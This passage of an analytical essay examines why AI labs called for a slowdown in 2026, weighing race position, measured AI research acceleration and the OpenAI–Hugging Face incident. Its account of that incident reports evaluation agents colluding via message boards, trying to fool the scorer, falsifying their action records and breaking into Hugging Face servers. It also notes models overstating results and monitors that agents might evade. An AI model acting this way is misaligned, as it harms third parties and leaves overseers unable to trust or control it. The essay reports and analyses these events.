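Meta was behind too, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, opposed a slowdown. On 28 July he published a post arguing that widely available "personal superintelligence" would guard against control by a handful of companies and governments. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter, which appeared the same day. Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president for AI research, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed.

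Meta's place in the race can't explain both Zuckerberg's position and Zhao's. At most it can explain the position of Zuckerberg, who is accountable for the company's share price.

Zuckerberg was more direct on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, writing that each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safety required, and could take its own steps to do so. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same. He also argued that customers would not want misaligned agents, so the market would reward labs for fixing them. Later that month, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he still believed firms could pause individually.

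Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thinks Zuckerberg doesn't want anyone to stop Meta from catching up. This is plausible, but it means being behind can explain opposing a slowdown as easily as asking for one, unless we look at what the particular rule would do. A cap at GPT-4 would have left Musk's new company free to work, whereas an industry-wide slowdown would have held Meta back along with everyone else. On that reading, Musk in 2023 and Zuckerberg in 2026 both took the side that suited a lab that was behind.

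Zuckerberg's own post casts doubt on this, though. He wrote that labs should commit most of their computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", and said that Meta was doing so. If that is true, limits on AI that builds AI would slow Meta only a little and its rivals a lot, so a self-interested lab in Meta's position should have welcomed them. Either Meta plans to use AI in its research more than he implied, or he has some other objection, such as the fear of concentrated power he had described in July.

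Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, similarly said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia is not one of the competing labs, but it sells processors to most of them.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese labs had the most to gain from an American slowdown. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, reached frontier-level performance with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not visibly supported or opposed the calls for a slowdown. Their silence is weak evidence about their motives, because a lab that hoped its rivals would stop might well say nothing and keep training.

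Open-weight models also weaken the argument that a leading American lab could profit from a pause. During the pause, anyone could build on the best downloadable model, and customers could switch to it as it caught up. Anthropic would stay ahead of OpenAI but lose its lead over free models. To keep that lead, it would need Chinese labs to stop or slow down too.

One part of Amodei's programme would slow labs that are behind without slowing the leader. On 27 July he called for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. These two measures are the best evidence that Anthropic wants to protect its position. But Amodei was already arguing for chip controls in January 2025, when OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic. He gave the same reason then, that authoritarian governments must not build the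 most powerful AI.

Huang organised a letter in support of open models, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed. Willison (2026), in *2nd August 2026*, noted that Anthropic was missing. Three days after the letter, Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. OpenAI supported both the open-models letter and the pacing letter within a week, so a lab can favour both open models and a slowdown. Axios described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide.

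### Would a slowdown hide a plateau?

Perhaps all the labs are in the same bad position. EconoTimes raises the possibility that a coordinated pause would be "a convenient public reason for a plateau in AI model performance". High-quality training data is getting harder to find and data centres take a long time to build. If progress were about to stall, every lab would have a reason to say it had slowed down on purpose.

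The evidence shows that AI progress has sped up rather than stalled. Since early 2026, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's code has been falling about seven times as fast as before. AI has also made advances on major open problems in mathematics, where a lab's marketing can't affect whether a result is correct. And a Chinese lab reached the frontier with a model it gives away, which would be odd if the American labs could only make further progress by spending more money.

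Sales are less useful here. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, but some of that came from new customers finding existing models. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, then rose by only 25% between the end of July and the end of October. That slowdown could be a sign of a plateau, but growth of 25% a quarter still multiplies revenue by 2.4 in a year. Anthropic has also just spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, so the slowdown may be due to a shortage of computers rather than a lack of ideas.

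Amodei's behavior would also be strange if he were hiding a plateau. He promised that progress would still seem fast, and he invited outside evaluators to inspect Anthropic's training. Those evaluators would be among the first to notice if the training had stopped working.

### How much can so few cases settle?

The table shows each lab's standing in the race and its stance on a pause. "Catching up" means the stance would help a lab that was behind, and "frozen lead" means it would help a leading lab stay ahead.

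| Date | Lab | Standing | Stance | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | X.AI (Musk) | Two weeks old, no model | Signed the six-month pause | Catching up |
| March 2023 | Anthropic, DeepMind | Behind GPT-4 | Leaders did not sign | Neither |
| April 2023 | OpenAI | Ahead | Rejected the letter | Leader resisting a cap |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Ahead in valuation and revenue | Called for a pause mechanism | Frozen lead |
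| July 2026 | OpenAI | Behind in revenue | Endorsed tools for pacing | Unclear |
| July 2026 | SpaceXAI | Second in one model ranking | Absent from the letter | Neither |
| July and September 2026 | Meta | Behind | Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown; his chief scientist signed the letter | Catching up, for Zuckerberg only |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google | Behind Anthropic | Backed a slower pace for everyone | Neither |
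| 2026 | Moonshot | Near the frontier, open weights | Silent | Unclear |

Labs do not, as a rule, call for a pause because they are losing. Anthropic asked for a slowdown in 2026 when it was not behind, while Meta in 2026, and Anthropic and DeepMind in 2023, were behind and did not ask for one. These cases are enough to refute the general claim, although they would be too few to establish one. A lab may still have called for a pause on one occasion because it was losing, and Musk in 2023 is the obvious candidate.

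The frozen-lead argument has not been refuted, mainly because only one lab has been in a position to test it. If the five American labs had spoken in random order, the leader would have had a one in five chance of going first, so Anthropic going first is only weak evidence for the argument. The four endorsements of 12 September are not independent observations either, because three of them were replies to the fourth.

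A lab's position in the race also depends on the measure, and a critic can usually find one that shows the lab losing or winning. In July 2026, SpaceXAI was second in one ranking of models, while OpenAI was second in revenue. SpaceX's stock market value was more than $2 trillion, over twice Anthropic's valuation, but that included its rocket business.

A single lab would provide much better evidence if it opposed a binding halt while it was ahead, demanded one within weeks of losing its lead, and dropped the demand once it caught up, all without changing its view of the danger. Those reversals would be hard to explain by anything except its place in the race. Anthropic would face the opposite test if a rival overtook it, because a law on pacing could then hold it in second place and it would have to decide whether it still wanted one.

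## Does fear of recursive self-improvement move the labs?

Between 2023 and 2026 the labs' models became far more capable and took over much of the work of building their successors. A lab that fears where this leads could want to slow down whether it is ahead or behind. That would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards supporting a slowdown even as one overtook the other. But fear is a plausible motive only if AI is speeding up AI research and the labs' leaders had reason to think so when they spoke.

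### How research could outrun oversight

Suppose a lab needs six months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The second model then takes three months, the third takes six weeks and the fourth takes three weeks. Suppose people need six weeks to check a model properly. They can check the first model while the lab builds the second, and they finish checking the second just as the third is ready. But the fourth is ready when the checks on the third are only half done, so the lab must either leave it idle or put it to work before anyone knows whether the model that built it was safe.

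The checks may also get worse. In its June post, Anthropic wrote that human code review had become a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Claude now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, and the company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But a model reviewing a similar model's work may miss the same errors. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic's larger worry is that the occasional misalignment of today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

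A lab that believes this has two reasons to want its rivals to slow down too. First, a rival's uncontrolled AI would endanger everybody. Second, as progress accelerates, a lab that slows down alone falls further behind. Suppose a second lab follows the same schedule three months behind the first. When the first lab finishes its first model, the second is halfway through its own. About five and a quarter months later, the first lab has finished four models and the second has finished one. The second lab is still three months behind, but the first has finished three generations of models in the last three months.

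So a lab would lose most by slowing down alone at the very stage when it most needed to slow down. (A lab that cared only about winning would also want its rivals slowed, of course, so the request by itself doesn't reveal which kind of lab is making it.)

Real research won't double in speed so neatly. Anthropic cites *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, and experiments need computing power no matter how quickly a model can write them.

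### What Anthropic disclosed in June

Anthropic promised in May to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The June post contained the first large set of figures. Jack Clark said the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

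Besides Claude's share of the code, the post reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it is based on lines of code, regardless of quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reasoned that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, engineers who used to spend half their time on it could at most double their total output by coding faster. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI has sped up much of the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Anthropic has evidence of the second, since Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

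In a more controlled test, Anthropic has each new Claude model do a similar task: make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting program is and does not represent a speed-up of real training. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows very fast improvement at a task where people set the goal and the measure of success.

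Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. Its best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

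Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

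All these figures came from a company that was preparing to sell shares. In several cases Claude also did the judging.

### METR's assessment

Outside evidence came in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

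Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe that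 progress had hardly accelerated.

METR's confidence rests largely on evidence it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. A lab would want to keep such information secret whether it feared a faster race or was trying to win one.

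METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Measures of "speed" are easy to confuse. The first four rows below come from Anthropic or its staff, and the last two come from METR's analysis.

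| What someone measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times as much | Counts quantity only |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130 people) | People tend to overestimate |
| Staff estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | 12 times on average | Informal polls on Slack |
| Claude's speed-up of a small training program | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on the starting program |
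| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark score since October 2025 | 1.9 times the old rate | 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 times the old rate | Labs may tune to benchmarks differently |

Staff can feel 12 times faster while models improve only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. If better methods account for a fraction *s* of progress, and computation keeps growing as before, doubling the total means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

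1 + 1/s

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require methods to improve 3 times as fast if they account for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because a lab that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster.

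The match with the staff's 12 is suggestive, but both numbers are rough. Cotra's larger point is that the speed-up could lead to further speed-ups, and a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to revise their forecasts. All of them now expect AI to surpass a team of the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development.

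### Did Anthropic understate the acceleration?

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Crossing it can therefore depend on whether the speed-up is 1.8 or 2.1, a difference too small to measure reliably.

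In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in it implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

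In an earlier review of the February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown it. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The framework allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough. Relying on expectations also let Anthropic accept the conclusion without conceding that its existing models had already reached the threshold, as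 Cotra thinks they have.

This record counts against the view that Anthropic invented the danger to impress investors, since a company doing that would probably not publish the lower figure in August and keep the more alarming one private. But a company might also play down acceleration in a safety document, where crossing a threshold has consequences, and play it up in an essay, which carries no such consequences. Amodei published his September essay a few weeks after the risk report.

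### Can AI do the research by itself?

The best evidence that full automation is still some way off comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. Two newer models already knew of the method, which invalidated the test for them, but they still did not fully solve the task.

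Epoch's results are early and come from one method. They are compatible with METR's, because METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, while Epoch tested whether AI could make a discovery without people. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life".

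Epoch also found that the models overstated their results in their write-ups. This counts against their ability as researchers, and it also makes oversight harder. A lab that delegates research to models and relies on their reports could believe it had made progress, including on safety, when it had not.

OpenAI uses a different threshold. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached "High" for AI self-improvement. Yet The Decoder reported that Sol, the largest of them, had carried out the later stages of training for Luna, the smallest, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI endorsed the July letter less than three weeks after publishing the card. The danger had not arrived by OpenAI's own tests, which fits its view at the time that pacing would be needed later.

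The people best placed to doubt that AI R&D is accelerating have mostly moved towards believing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. By Mowshowitz's reading, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

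### Doubts inside the labs

If fear of recursive self-improvement leads labs to endorse a pause, the people closest to the work should feel it most. The signatures on the July letter fit this, since Claude does much of the research at Anthropic, and Anthropic had by far the largest share of its staff sign. Pachocki also signed, four months before he proposed his limits on perplexity.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that the stronger models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop.

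Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. It might also make oversight harder, since outsiders would see less of what the labs had built. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. This is a smaller concession, because a lab can delay a release and continue its research.

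Staff pressure could move an executive who felt no fear, because researchers are scarce and a lab that ignores them may lose them to a rival. But not all the pressure came from staff. Amodei signed the July letter himself, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The executives and their senior researchers seem to have shifted their positions together, as one would expect if they had seen the same internal results.

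### Fear or promotion?

The timing of Anthropic's actions fits fear of self-improvement fairly well. In May it promised to report on self-improvement, and in June it called for a pause mechanism, before the Hugging Face break-in and months before the midterm elections. The hardest date to explain is February, when it dropped its promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. By METR's measure, its progress had already been accelerating for four months. But much of the early acceleration probably had causes other than self-improvement, and in its risk report that month Anthropic rated the danger from automated research as very low. Its leaders may well have become frightened only after that.

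The labs' requests are also consistent with fear of recursive self-improvement. The July letter and Amodei's waiting period are both aimed at the use of AI to build better AI, the activity from which the labs expect their largest gains. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for rules on chatbots or deepfakes instead. OpenAI's proposed cap on capability fits less neatly, since it would apply even to a model built entirely by people.

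Even so, the labs are still working to automate research as fast as they can. OpenAI reported that the number of tokens its models produced per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Critics such as Gary Marcus see the warnings as promotion, and investors could easily take "our AI may soon build its own successor" as a reason to buy shares. In June, Nolan reported similar suspicions about hype before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

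Anthropic answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that if it stopped alone, another developer would take the lead, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It also expects automated research to bring large benefits in science and medicine, and hopes that models might find solutions to alignment that people haven't found. The example of three months turning into three generations shows why a frightened lab might keep going. But the same reasoning would justify never stopping, because the disadvantage of falling behind grows as research speeds up.

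That defence covers steps that would make Anthropic lose its lead, but it doesn't obviously cover METR's planned check on how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic already had the right to redact METR's findings, so it could have let the evaluators finish without revealing anything to rivals.

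Still, promotion is a poor explanation for why Anthropic let METR see its internal evidence. METR might have found an acceleration of only 1.1, which would have embarrassed a company promoting the idea that AI was about to build itself. Instead, evaluators who had expected little acceleration became more worried after seeing the evidence. Amodei and his senior staff had seen at least as much, and it would be strange if it hadn't worried them too. The evidence that fear moved Musk and Hassabis is much weaker. METR assessed only Anthropic, and agreeing with Amodei's essay doesn't show that either man had seen similar acceleration in his own lab.

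## Do incidents and public backlash move the labs?

Musk and Hassabis may not have seen the kind of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but everyone in the industry knew about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. An incident can influence a lab by changing what its leaders believe about their models or what the public will tolerate. If public tolerance changes, the leaders may have to respond whatever they believe.

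Lab leaders who have learned something from an incident will probably respond to the findings, including details the public ignores, and worry even if it happened at a rival. If leaders only fear the public, they will probably respond to headlines and polls instead and be glad to let the rival take the blame.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses for the public because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

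Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

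OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that the models had been trying to get the solutions to the test. Five weeks later, METR's investigators, who included a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without touching Hugging Face, and the attack did not raise their scores.

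The corrected motive is more worrying than the original one because a model that steals answers is cheating on one test, while these agents spent days studying how to deceive whatever was judging them. Some gave up their own chances of passing so that the group could learn something. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. However, every case the investigators saw was a small trial, and the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

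Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without the report noting it. The scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did but much less about how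 likely it is to happen again.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the security team dealt with a related outage without understanding what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.

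OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it did intend to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. Five weeks after the disclosure, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued and some other work was slowly restarting. The halt was real, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays, but it covered only part of the company's training.

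OpenAI also made lasting changes. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

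These remedies closely fit the failure, which weakens the incident as an argument for slowing down. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. It also estimated that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, OpenAI should have taken them, but it isn't obvious why Google should train its models more slowly.

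One reply is that precautions take time to build, and OpenAI had fallen behind with its own. Another is that these particular precautions may not last. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only as long as the model writes down its real reasoning, and agents that were already trying to falsify their records might eventually get good at doing so. OpenAI itself drew the moderate conclusion that it wanted to keep safeguards ahead of the risk, "including pacing capabilities when needed".

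### Did the calls for a slowdown follow the incident?

Anthropic called for a pause mechanism on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the incident cannot have caused that call.

The employees' letter appeared a week after the disclosure, but it had so many signatures on its first day that it was probably in preparation before the disclosure. It is also about automated AI research, which had little to do with the break-in. The incident may well have persuaded more people to sign, but there is no earlier signature count to compare with.

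Altman's statements changed more visibly. According to Axios, he called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and he later told a podcast that AI development might need pacing to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI had talked of limiting growth since 2023 without halting anything, but within weeks of the incident it halted some of its training. Nothing else that happened to OpenAI that month seems to explain the halt.

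The details in METR's report seem to have influenced Amodei more than the initial news of the incident. He published his essay 53 days after OpenAI's first disclosure but only 17 days after the report, which he linked to. He described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. None of this was in OpenAI's disclosure, which described a few models "hyperfocused" on a test. If Amodei had only been reacting to bad press, he would have had more reason to write in July.

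He also declined an easy chance to blame a competitor. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab and might have gained customers by saying the opposite. (Anthropic had disclosed milder incidents of its own, so gloating would have been risky. And someone who wants rules for the whole industry needs the problem to belong to the whole industry.)

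But by September, Amodei also thought progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, and a former Anthropic researcher had just warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei had wanted the option of a slowdown before the incident, so at most the incident moved him from wanting the option to wanting to use it. The acceleration alone might have been enough.

The incident could also have mattered to leaders who learned nothing from it, by changing what they expected of their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a range of danger in which each firm would pace if it expected the other to. Before July, a lab leader who was privately worried could not be sure that his rivals were worried too. Afterward, he could be fairly sure that they had all read about the same swarm and that a call for restraint would not sound eccentric. This might explain why three rivals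 endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, when Anthropic's June post had brought no such response.

### What the public thought

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin names the hack as the first of three causes of a broad shift in public opinion. The other two are people's misuse of AI and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings. The polls, however, show surprisingly little sign of such a shift.

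In February, five months before the incident, 63% of American adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, two months after the disclosure and two weeks after the chief executives' statements, 64% told the polling centre AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

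The two polls are not perfectly comparable because Pew's February poll let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly" in February, compared with about 65% in September, when nearly everyone picked one of the three substantive answers. The extra percentage point is therefore not evidence of a small rise. Sampling error could also hide a change of three or four points, but a large swing against AI should have shown up, and none did.

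A longer series from Pew Research Center (2026) points the same way. Pew has asked since 2021 how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. This rise in concern came at about the time that Altman was rejecting the six-month pause, three years before he called for pacing, which suggests that public opinion alone doesn't move labs.

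| Dates | Pollster and sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew, probably 5,119 adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg, 1,330 adults | Whether they support new data centres in their area | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neutral |
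| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew, 3,488 adults | Whether "increased use" of AI "in daily life" makes them feel more excited or concerned | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. A September CBS News poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is close to what the lab leaders were asking for. In a March Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). That figure deserves less weight than results from questions that offer several answers, because Public Citizen campaigns for regulation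 and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

A better test of public support for safety rules is whether it holds when the rules have drawbacks. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, who generally backed safety rules even if the rules slowed development or put America's lead at risk. Amodei wants a slowdown to stop before it uses up that lead, so the voters were willing to go further than he was.

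These questions don't measure how much AI mattered to people, which may have changed in 2026. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI was moving too fast may not have cared enough to vote on it until 2026. AI became a campaign issue before the midterm elections, and data centres were a major reason.

### The anger over data centres

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 31% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area, more than the 21% who supported them at all. Communities worry about energy costs and other local effects. In September, Berkowitz listed the unpopularity of data centres among the pressures on the chief executives. By October, data centres had become prominent in major political races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

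Slowing frontier development would do little for people who live next to data centres. A lab that trains its next model more slowly can still need all the buildings it has planned to serve its customers. Neither Amodei's waiting period nor Pachocki's limits on perplexity would lower anyone's electricity bill. A lab trying to calm local anger about data centres would have offered to pay for power lines or to build less, but Anthropic was committing to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing at the time.

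Unpopularity could still have had an indirect effect, by making politicians more willing to act against AI companies on any grounds. That would give the labs a reason to look responsible in general, but it wouldn't explain why they chose to talk about the speed of research. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The labs' proposals address human control but not the protection of workers.

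### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He called the company a public nuisance, accused it of misleading the public about safety, and asked a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A coalition of 15 states had separately demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

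Bonta's suit came two months after the chief executives' statements, so it can't have prompted them, although they may have feared a suit like it. It is more useful as an example of concrete backlash, in which Bonta sought changes in OpenAI's behavior without asking the industry to slow down.

OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot for the world. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has a financial interest in presenting the incident as a problem that all labs share and should solve together, because California's account is that one company was careless and should pay. Its spokesman replied that the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every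 major lab had identified.

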